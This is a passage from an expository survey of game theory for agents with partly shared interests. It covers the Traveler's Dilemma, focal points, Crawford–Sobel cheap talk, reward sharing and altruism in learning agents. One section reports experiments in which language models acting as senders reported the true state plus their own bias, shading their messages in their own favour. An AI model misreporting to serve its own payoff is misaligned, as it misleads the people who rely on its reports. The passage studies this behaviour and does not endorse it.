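Randomising does not help, because choosing 7 is never a best response, whatever an agent believes about the other. If there is any chance that the other will choose 6 or 7, 6 is better. If the other is certain to choose something lower, the agent does better to match the highest level it thinks the other might choose, because that gives it a chance of a bonus. Once both agents have ruled out 7, they can rule out 6 for the same reason, and so on down to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would also end up at 0.

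They call these agents "almost perfectly aligned", because their payoffs are never more than 4 apart and each is always close to overall quality. The payoff correlation gives a different picture. Let *s* be 1 if agent 1's quality is lower, −1 if agent 2's is lower and 0 if they are equal. The payoffs are then *q* + 2 + 2*s* for agent 1 and *q* + 2 − 2*s* for agent 2. With equal weights on all outcomes, *q* and *s* are uncorrelated, so

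*r* = (Var *q* − 4 Var *s*) / (Var *q* + 4 Var *s*),

where Var is the variance. With eight quality levels, Var *q* is 3.53 and 4 Var *s* is 3.50, so the correlation is about 0.00. The agents' shared interest in quality almost exactly cancels their rivalry over the bonus. Each agent's payoff still has a correlation of 0.71 with overall quality, so they are much closer to the goal of good service than to each other.

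But Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that adding quality levels can bring the agents as close to perfect alignment as we like. With 100 levels, from 0 to 99, Var *q* is 555.5 and 4 Var *s* is 3.96, so the correlation is 0.99. Going one level lower still increases an agent's payoff by 1, so the only equilibrium is still level 0. The agents now agree about almost everything, yet they could lose 99 units of quality, up from 7.

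An agent gains by going one level lower whenever half the bonus is bigger than the gap between levels, because it gives up one level of quality and gets the full bonus instead of half. This condition depends little on the correlation. The table includes a version with wider gaps, taken from Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*.

| Quality levels | Bonus for being lower | Payoff correlation | Qualities both agents can choose in equilibrium |
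|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 7** | 4 | 0.00 | Only 0 |
| **0 to 7** | 2.1 | 0.57 | Only 0 |
| **0 to 7** | 1.9 | 0.63 | Any level, including 7 |
| **0 to 100 in steps of 10** | 22 | 0.72 | Only 0 |
| **0 to 99** | 4 | 0.99 | Only 0 |

A correlation of 0.63 is compatible with the best outcome in one version, but even 0.99 is not high enough in another. No correlation cut-off would therefore separate the games in which agents can sustain good service from those in which they can't.

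### Equilibrium depends on what each agent can change

When agent 1 goes from level 7 to level 6, its payoff rises from 9 to 10, agent 2's falls from 9 to 6, and quality falls by 1. Only agent 1's gain of 1 matters for equilibrium, but the payoff correlation also reflects comparisons between outcomes that neither agent can choose between alone. In the game with 100 levels, the correlation is high mainly because both agents strongly prefer high-quality outcomes, such as both being at 99, to low-quality ones, such as both being at 0. But when both are at 99, each agent gains by moving to 98, because the bonus is larger than the loss of quality.

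We can make this precise by separating the part of an agent's payoff that depends on its own action from the part that does not. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 1 if it defects, plus 3 if the other cooperates. The agent has no control over the 3, so removing it would change neither its best response nor the equilibrium. Nor would adding 1 when the other defects. After both changes, each agent's payoff is simply the number of agents who defect:

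| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Only agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Only agent 2 defects** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoff correlation is −0.6 in the original game and 1 in the new one. Yet an agent gains exactly 1 by defecting in either game, so defecting is its best response in both. Mutual defection is the best outcome only in the new game.

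Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of such games in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is a single function *P* of the outcome such that, whenever one agent changes its action from *a* to *a*′ while the other does *b*,

*u*₁(*a*′, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *P*(*a*′, *b*) − *P*(*a*, *b*),

and the same holds for agent 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *P* is the number of defections. Any outcome with the highest value of *P* is an equilibrium. If agents take turns to make changes that benefit themselves, *P* rises every time, so in a finite game they must eventually reach an equilibrium.

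*P* need not be anything the agents want, and some games have no such function. In the constant-sum version of Schelling's story, one of the two men always gains by changing stations, so they could cycle through the four outcomes forever. *P* would have to rise with every change, which is impossible because they keep returning to the same outcomes.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that people who act through agents can do far worse than they could have done, even if each agent has exactly the same preferences as its owner and always plays a best response. This can happen in the only equilibrium of a game with two agents and two actions, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

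Nearly identical payoffs do limit how much an agent can gain by leaving the outcome that is best for the service. If each agent's payoff is overall quality plus a bonus of at most 4, no agent can gain more than 4 by abandoning the highest quality, and in the Traveler's Dilemma it gains only 1. A fine of slightly more than 1 for providing the lower quality would make 7 an equilibrium. But 0 would still be an equilibrium, so the agents would face the same kind of problem as the students in the minimum-effort experiments.

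### When a small difference spoils an obvious answer

People who want to meet but can't communicate often succeed by choosing something that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. He thought this would also work when their interests conflict slightly. In his view, a rational player can accept a focal point that gives them the smaller share, because meeting matters more than who gains most.

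Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this idea in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one task, players chose between options labelled X and Y, and received money only if their choices matched. When both options paid both players the same amount, the labels helped them match, usually on X. When X paid slightly more to one player and Y paid slightly more to the other, the labels hardly helped.

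*Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the most extreme cases, a payoff difference of 2% was enough to make players match less often than if they had chosen at random. Suppose X pays 5.1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, Y pays the reverse, and a mismatch pays nothing. With equal weights on the four outcomes, the correlation between the players' payoffs is more than 0.999. Both players care far more about matching than about which option they match on, but they prefer different options, and the choice between X and Y is the only one they have to make.

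When players had a small conflict of interest, they tended to choose the option that was better for the other player, which simple greed would not explain. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest an explanation based on the levels of reasoning in cognitive hierarchy theory. Suppose a player gets 5.1 if both choose her favourite option and 5 if both choose her partner's, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will choose his own favourite. Choosing his favourite gives her an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3, while choosing her own gives 0.4 × 5.1 = 2.04, so she gives way. If he reasons in the same way, he gives way too, and they fail to coordinate. If each player's favourite paid 10 instead of 5.1, holding out would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and both would insist on their own favourites.

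On this account, players use labels only to break ties between payoffs, so even a tiny difference makes the labels irrelevant. Isoni and colleagues think this overstates the effect of small differences. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013), they replaced X and Y with a table of valuable discs, some closer to one player and some to the other. Each player claimed discs without communicating, and neither earned anything if both claimed the same disc. In some games the most equal way to share all the discs gave each player £5, while in others it gave one player £5 and the other £6. Players tended to claim the discs nearest to them in both cases, and this produced better results than when all the discs were equally far from both players. But the tendency was weaker when the shares were unequal.

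The difference between the experiments may come from how they presented the choice. Players in the 2008 experiment saw two ways of dividing the money side by side, which drew attention to who would get more. A disc on a player's own side of the table may instead seem to belong to that player. Isoni and colleagues do not reject the earlier result, though, because conflict made coordination harder in both experiments.

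They then asked whether players would coordinate better if they knew less about the conflict. In some games in a later version of the disc game, each player knew only her own payoffs. She could not tell whether the other player had the same favourite disc, so her payoffs could not help her coordinate. Yet players found it hard to ignore their payoffs, and did no better than when they knew about the conflict. When neither player knew any exact payoffs, the positions of the discs helped more. The researchers had expected these players to do as well as players in games without conflict, but the positions still helped them less.

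*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) changed one rule so that players who claimed the same disc no longer lost their earnings from other discs. A player's best response was then to claim every disc, whatever she expected the other player to do, but if both did so, neither earned anything. Among 100 participants in 24 games, the share who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63%, and it was above half in only four games. Most of the others claimed one of the shares that divided the discs as equally as possible, and players were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones. Many people therefore gave up a possible gain to follow an obvious division, but enough people claimed everything that both players could still end up with nothing.

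## How much agents with partly different interests can tell each other

Agents can coordinate by telling each other what they know, but the listener has to consider whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, and a finance director sets the budget. The director wants to provide exactly what the project needs, but knows only that this is between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. The department head wants $50,000 more than the project needs. Their interests are close, since neither wants a $900,000 project to get $100,000. But the director still can't simply believe the department head's figures, because the department head would gain by overstating the need by $50,000.

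Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives an exact relationship between how far two agents' interests differ and how much one can tell the other.

### Why precise messages fail and vague ones survive

A sender learns a number ω between 0 and 1, called the state, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The message is "cheap talk", which means that it costs nothing to send and that nobody can check it or punish a lie. In the standard case, every value of ω is equally likely and the payoffs are

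receiver: −(*a* − ω)²

sender: −(*a* − ω − *b*)².

The receiver's favourite action is ω and the sender's is ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. In the budget example, *b* is 0.05, measured in millions. Both agents know *b*, which is a strong assumption. The Werewolf players in Fauchard and colleagues' experiments, for example, did not know when a teammate wanted them to lose.

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the director believed every figure, a department head whose project needs 0.40 would ask for 0.45 and get it. The director could subtract 0.05 from every request, but then the department head would ask for 0.50. Whatever correction the director makes, the department head gains by asking for a little more.

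Now suppose the department head can say only "small", "medium" or "large", and the director responds with a budget of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A department head whose project needs 0.40 would like 0.45. Saying "medium" gets them 0.15 less than that and saying "large" gets them 0.28 more, so "medium" is the better choice. With only three words available, the department head can't exaggerate slightly, and exaggerating a lot would overshoot the budget they want.

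These messages work only if the boundaries between them are in the right places. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three boundaries in a row. We can find the distances between them in four steps:

1. A receiver who knows only that ω is between *x* and *y* does best to choose the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. Between *y* and *z*, the best action is (*y* + *z*)/2.
2. A sender whose number is exactly *y* must be indifferent between these two actions. Otherwise, senders just to one side of *y* would switch to the other message. The sender's favourite action, *y* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints: *y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4.
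3. Rearranging gives *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.
4. The lengths of all *N* intervals add up to 1, so the first has a length of [1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)]/*N*. This must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

When *b* is 0.05, the expression in step 4 is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The three intervals have lengths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. "Typical error" is the square root of the receiver's average squared error. The payoff correlation weights every combination of state and action equally.

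| Bias *b* | Informative messages | Boundaries | Typical error | Payoff correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.999 |
| **0.05** | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| **0.25** | None | – | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Even a small conflict of interest greatly reduces how much information the sender can convey. With a bias of 0.01, the agents' payoffs are almost perfectly correlated, yet the typical error is nearly six times the bias. For a small bias *b*, the error is close to √(*b*/3), so halving the error requires cutting the bias to a quarter of its size. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the sender can't convey anything, although the agents still have a good deal in common.

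The sender loses from this too. With a bias of 0.05, the sender's average loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the receiver always knew the truth. Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that a sender may do better by committing to tell the truth. The receiver knows that a sender who can't commit would be tempted to exaggerate every time.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions than the ones used here. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in their proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is still correct.

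### An upper limit that agents may not reach

With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages, divided at 0.40, and another in which the messages mean nothing. In the latter, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages. This "babbling" equilibrium exists even when the agents have identical preferences.

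Before learning the state, both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Crawford and Sobel thought this made it the natural one to expect. But as in the Hi-Lo game, agents may not reach an equilibrium even if it is better for both of them.

Consulting a second sender can raise the limit. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe models in which a receiver can learn the whole truth from two biased senders. The receiver can compare their messages and respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts both senders. If the state has several dimensions, the receiver can instead ask each sender about a dimension on which that sender's interests match the receiver's.

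A less reliable channel can also help, as in this game with two equally likely states. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **State 2** | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If messages always arrive, the receiver takes action 3 whatever the sender says. Honest messages would lead the receiver to take action 2 in state 2. That is the worst result for the sender, who would therefore claim to be in state 1.

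Now suppose the sender's only message is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, and the sender releases it only in state 1. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state and takes action 1. If it doesn't, the probability of state 2 is 2/3, and actions 2 and 3 both give the receiver an expected payoff of 2. The receiver can therefore take action 3, which protects the sender in state 2. Each agent's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

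### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first laboratory test in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (1995). The states and actions were the numbers 1 to 4, and a message could name one state or several neighbouring ones. Four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds with changing partners. According to Blume and colleagues, senders revealed more and receivers earned more when their preferences were closer, but when preferences were further apart, no equilibrium fitted what people did.

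In the working paper *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in 2006), Cai and Wang designed a game whose equilibria were easier to tell apart than those of the earlier game, where receivers were often indifferent between two actions. The states were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and receivers could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver did best by matching the state, while the sender wanted an action *d* higher than the state. Participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, never had the same partner twice.

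In the table, the correlation between state and message measures how much senders revealed, and the correlation between state and action measures how much of that information affected receivers' choices. "Theory" refers to the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias *d* | States the sender can tell apart in theory | State and message: theory | State and message: actual | State and action: theory | State and action: actual |
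|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | All five | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| **1.2** | 1–3 from 5–9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| **2** | 1 from 3–9 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| **4** | None | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Senders revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts. But they revealed more than it predicts at every bias except the smallest, where the theory allows complete honesty. At a bias of 4, the theory predicts that messages carry no information. Yet many senders added 4 to the true state, so their messages were still informative. When a sender reported a 5, the true state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25, compared with an average of 5 across all states.

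Receivers did not benefit from this extra information. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by choosing 5 every time. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the 29.5 that the theory predicts, because receivers responded to messages they should have discounted.

Cai and Wang's main explanation uses levels of reasoning, as cognitive hierarchy theory does, but its simplest senders tell the truth and its simplest receivers believe them, instead of choosing at random. More sophisticated senders report the action they want, receivers one step ahead subtract the bias, and so on. About 75% of participants fitted one of these types. The action is too high when a sender who exaggerates meets a receiver who believes everything, and too low when an honest sender meets a receiver who subtracts the bias. These mismatches help explain why actions followed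 the state less closely than the messages did.

People may also dislike lying, and paying them in an experiment does not remove that motive. Inexperience seems a less likely explanation, because Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. Later studies confirm the general pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* concludes from 25 years of experiments that less information passes when preferences differ more, but finds little or no evidence that people divide the states into intervals as the theory predicts.

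### Language models and learning algorithms as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the role of sender in the standard case, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Like many of Cai and Wang's students, the models usually reported the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

The researchers scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). Without one model that often ignored the required format, the average score was 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative equilibria at those biases would score 0.53 and 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoffs made almost no difference.

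This is weak evidence of honesty, because the models had nothing to gain from being vague. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned what a model's messages meant by comparing them with the true states. It could remove any constant exaggeration, so a model that reported the state plus 0.12 had an average loss of about 0.014, compared with 0.050 if it had used the equilibrium's two intervals. In effect, the procedure let the models commit to a way of reporting, which Crawford and Sobel's sender cannot do.

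When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The researchers then gave a number that was two too high, so no equilibrium could have that many intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the true intervals anyway, in 9% to 35% of its messages. The others may have been reproducing a known formula instead of working out what a sender should do.

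Algorithms that learn by playing the game may never settle on Crawford and Sobel's intervals. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that the game has no stable outcome for such algorithms when the sender wants higher actions than the receiver. In its simulations, the sender typically used the same message for all states above a threshold and almost fully revealed the states below it. The messages below the threshold kept changing because a sender in one state could always gain by using the message for the state just above.

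### Information without common interest

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender always wants more than the receiver does, by a fixed amount. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied a much wider variety of conflicts in *Communication and Common Interest* (2013). In their games, the sender sees which of three equally likely states has occurred and sends one of three signals, and the receiver then chooses one of three acts.

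The score *C* measures common interest by comparing how the sender and receiver rank three acts in each of three states. Each state has three pairs of acts, so there are nine comparisons in all. If there are no ties, *C* is the share of these comparisons on which the two agree. It is 1 if they rank the acts identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always opposite.

For each level of *C*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random payoffs from 0 to 99. They used a computer to search each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depended on the state, which can happen only if the signals carry information and the receiver uses it. Only a small minority of games with low *C* had such an equilibrium, but the share rose with every increase in *C*. Even when *C* was 1, the share reached only about eight in nine, because in the remaining games the same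 act was best for the receiver in every state. The search could miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

A few games had an informative equilibrium even though *C* was 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed this simpler example, with the sender's payoff first:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Act 2** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| **Act 3** | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

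The agents' rankings are opposite in every state. In the equilibrium, the sender uses signal X in state 1, signal Y in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses act 1 after X. After Y, it chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

The receiver would prefer act 3 if X always meant state 1. But when the receiver sees X, there is a one-in-three chance that the state is 2, where act 3 gives the receiver nothing. The receiver therefore does better with act 1, which has an expected payoff of 4.67, compared with 4 for act 3. The sender has no reason to change either. In state 1, X gives the sender 5 and Y gives 4, while in the other two states both signals give 2. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

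This works partly because, in state 1, act 1 is nearly as good for each agent as their best act. *C* doesn't capture this because it counts only rankings. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez tried a stricter measure that also depends on whether the agents agree about which acts are better than average. They still found informative equilibria at a score of 0, but they do not claim that any exist in constant-sum games. The equilibrium above is also fragile, because after signal Y, act 1 would be just as good for the receiver as the other two acts, and a receiver who always chose act 1 would no longer be using the signals.

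In the budget game, by contrast, a department head with a bias of 0.25 agrees with the director about 76% of the time when we compare every pair of possible budgets in every state, yet can't tell the director anything. *C* is therefore a good guide to what usually happens across many random games, but not to whether two particular agents can communicate.

An equilibrium may also exist without agents ever reaching it. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2016) addressed this by modelling how signalling evolves. The degree of common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between sender and receiver. In rare cases, a substantial amount continued to pass as strategies evolved, even though the agents had almost no common interest.

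## Agents that share only part of their rewards

A designer can raise the degree of common interest between two agents by giving each a share of the other's rewards. Suppose the numbers in Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma are litres of fuel, and each robot's utility is (1 − *s*) times its own fuel plus *s* times the other's. The robots are selfish when *s* = 0 and have identical preferences when *s* = 1/2.

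| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4*s*, 4 − 4*s* |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4 − 4*s*, 4*s* | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 does better by cooperating when 3 is more than 4 − 4*s*. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 does better by cooperating when 4*s* is more than 1. Both conditions hold only when *s* is above 1/4, so cooperation becomes dominant halfway to full alignment.

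| Share *s* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff correlation** | −0.6 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| **Dominant action** | Defect | Defect | Neither | Cooperate | Cooperate |

At the threshold, an agent's own action makes no difference to its payoff, so each payoff depends only on what the other agent does. The two actions are unrelated when all outcomes are weighted equally, so the payoff correlation is 0. This works because cooperating has the same effect whatever the other agent does. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a share of 1/4 is also just enough to make the highest quality an equilibrium, both with eight quality levels and with 100, even though the original correlation is 0.00 with eight levels and 0.99 with 100.

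### How much sharing is enough?

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) defined a general threshold of this kind. They add α times the group's total welfare to each agent's payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. It equals an agent's gain from leaving that outcome divided by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2. For two agents, α corresponds to a share of α/(1 + 2α), which is again 1/4.

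Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter test. Cooperation has to be dominant, meaning that it is an agent's best choice whatever the other does. They find that agents in the same Prisoner's Dilemma can keep at most three quarters of their rewards if they are to meet this test. The two tests agree here but not in the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game, so the selfishness level is 0, but in Willis and colleagues' version each agent has to give up a third of its reward before cooperation is dominant.

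In Willis and colleagues' approach, agents sign a contract to hand over part of whatever they earn, which ties their payoffs together without requiring them to care about each other. The approach needs a way to enforce the contract and a currency that all the agents value equally.

Larger groups may need to share much more. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward by cooperating, while the others gain 3 units, split equally. If every agent keeps part of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, the most it can keep without cooperation leaving it worse off is 75% in a pair, 60% in a group of three and only 14% in a group of 20. In all three cases, each agent gives any one other agent's reward a third of the weight it gives its own. The group of 20 has to share most of its rewards because each agent gives this weight to 19 others.

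Targeted sharing can avoid this. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, each of which can help only the next one. If each agent gives a quarter of its reward to the agent that can help it, and nothing to the other agent, all three can keep 75% of their own rewards.

In some games the selfishness level is infinite, meaning that nothing short of full alignment produces the best total. One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When output can vary continuously, a firm that produces slightly more than its share of the best joint amount clearly gains, while the firms' total profit hardly changes. But partial sharing can still achieve a lot. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. Their joint profit is 0.222 if they are selfish, 0.240 if each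 gives the other a quarter of its profit, and 0.250 at best. Full alignment would mean each giving the other half, so going halfway there closes 64% of the gap between the selfish and best joint profits.

### When more concern leads to a worse outcome

Suppose two agents each need to rent a server. Server A costs 10 and server B costs 24, and agents that choose the same server split its cost. A selfish agent always chooses A. If the other agent chooses A, the selfish agent pays 5 on A instead of 24 on B. If the other agent chooses B, the selfish agent pays 10 on A instead of 12 on B. Two selfish agents therefore both choose A, which is the best outcome for the pair.

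Now suppose each agent gives weight *s* to the other's cost and 1 − *s* to its own, and both are on B, where each pays 12. If one agent moves to A, it pays 10 and leaves the other to pay the whole 24. Its weighted cost is then 10(1 − *s*) + 24*s*, or 10 + 14*s*, which is more than 12 when *s* is above 1/7. Above that value, both staying on B is an equilibrium, although it costs the pair 24 instead of the 10 they would pay if both used A. Even fully aligned agents could get stuck on B, because one moving alone would raise the total cost to 34. Selfish agents would simply choose A, but agents that care enough about each other face a coordination problem like Hi-Lo.

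Both agents choosing A is still an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer proved that once a best outcome is an equilibrium at one level of concern, it remains one at every higher level. But concern can also add worse equilibria, a danger the selfishness level doesn't account for.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied this danger across several classes of games. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible cost, and their "robust" version also covers some patterns of play that are not equilibria. This ratio rises with altruism in cost-sharing games like the one with the servers, and in congestion games, where agents slow each other down by using the same resources. But in a simpler kind of congestion game, where each agent picks one resource from the same list and delays rise linearly with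 the number of users, their upper bound on the ratio for equilibria falls as altruism increases. These results concern worst cases, so they do not show that altruism usually does harm.

Altruism can also weaken threats. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists can be exploited and may struggle to enforce agreements, because they are reluctant to punish betrayals.

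*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) models this with two players who give each other gifts in every round. A gift of size *a* adds *a* to the recipient's payoff and, in one version, subtracts *a*⁴ from the giver's. The best gift is 0.63, which gives each player a net gain of 0.47 per round. If either player gives less, both permanently return to the gifts they would make without an agreement. The table uses Nakao's formulas to show how much the players must value the future for this threat to work.

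| Weight on the other player | Gift without an agreement | Net gain without an agreement | Lowest discount factor that sustains the best gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **0.1** | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| **0.2** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **0.3** | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| **0.4** | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Two players with a discount factor of 0.3 can sustain the best gift if they are selfish, but not if each gives the other a weight of 0.2. The altruists are less tempted to cheat, but they also lose less if they do, because each knows the other will keep giving 0.40 whatever happens. They still get 79% of the best net gain without any agreement.

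The result depends on the cost of giving. If a gift costs *a*² instead, altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain. Altruism also helps in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with only two actions, where players punish by defecting. The lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation falls from 0.33 when *s* is 0 to 0.09 when *s* is 0.2.

Moderate altruism is worst in Nakao's game but best in Povey (2020), *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*. Islanders in Povey's game finish a beer one at a time and then either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. They can deter littering by threatening to throw bottles at anyone who litters. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish, so keeping the island clean generally requires a moderate level of altruism.

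Studies of people provide some evidence of these effects. Nakao cites Ahlin and Townsend's study of group lending in Thailand, which found lower repayment where altruism was stronger. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people gave away in a simple sharing task with how they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. More generous people cooperated more when the game had no cooperative equilibrium, but generosity made no clear difference when self-interest could sustain cooperation.

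### Learning agents with mixed rewards

All these results assume that agents work out their best responses. Agents that learn by trial and error may behave differently, and in several experiments they did better as a group when they shared only part of their rewards.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1. The agent learns from

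ψ × (own reward) + φ × (team's average reward) + ω × (everyone's average reward).

They first tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner *b*. In each round an agent meets a teammate with probability *v*. If it does not know in advance whose team its partner is on, Radke and colleagues calculate that cooperating pays when

φ(*v* − 2*c*/(*b* + *c*)) + ω(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ ψ*c*.

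The right-hand side is the personal cost of cooperating, and the ω term is the benefit to the average of the two players. The φ term is positive only if the agent meets teammates often enough, which means *v* must be above 1/3 when *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. The φ term seems to be missing a factor of (*b* + *c*)/2, because without it the condition changes when we measure every reward in smaller units. The correction makes no difference to agents that care only about their team.

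In the experiments, 25 agents in five equal teams learned over a million rounds of pairings. Each agent could see its partner's team. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.2, selfish agents quickly learned to defect against everyone, and agents that shared all rewards learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents that shared rewards only within their team cooperated with teammates, as expected, but nearly all of them also learned to cooperate with outsiders. Across nine combinations of *c* and *v*, purely team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five, although the condition favours cooperation by them in only one.

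This helped the population, but it looks like a mistake when judged by the agents' own rewards, since a team loses *c* and gains nothing in that round when a member cooperates with an outsider. Radke and colleagues suggest that rewards from cooperating with teammates were so strong and steady that the agents carried the habit over to outsiders.

Their other test was Cleanup, a simulated world in which six agents, in three teams of two, can pick apples or clean a river. Each apple gives the agent that picks it a reward of 1. Cleaning gives no reward, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Radke and colleagues tried 21 sets of weights, with eight training runs for each. Completely selfish agents did worst. Some of the others were:

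| Weight on self, team and everyone | Usual division of labour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0, 1** | Four cleaners, two pickers | 230.3 |
| **0.2, 0, 0.8** | Two cleaners, four pickers | 305.5 |
| **0.2, 0.8, 0** | Two cleaners, four pickers | 299.4 |
| **0.4, 0.6, 0** | Four main pickers, fewer than two full-time cleaners | 249.8 |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on everyone's earned 33% more than agents that shared everything. When agents shared everything, cleaners received the same reward as pickers, and too many agents became cleaners. The small weight on their own reward led two more agents to pick in the orchard. Sharing mainly within teams also worked well, because two of the teams usually split into one cleaner and one picker. But when the weight on self rose to 0.4, some agents tried to rely on other teams to clean. Rewards in the best populations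 were also fairly equal, partly because the agents were sharing them.

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) had found a similar effect three years earlier with a different kind of individual reward, in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their agents had its own preferred way of doing a common task, like a musician with a favourite style, and the agents did not compete for anything. Agent *k* learned from αₖ times the shared reward plus (1 − αₖ) times a reward for doing the task in its preferred way.

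They showed that the best outcome for the team is an equilibrium if α*ₖ* is high enough. For example, if departing from that outcome would raise an agent's personal reward by 1 and lower the shared reward by 3, α*ₖ* must be above 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4.

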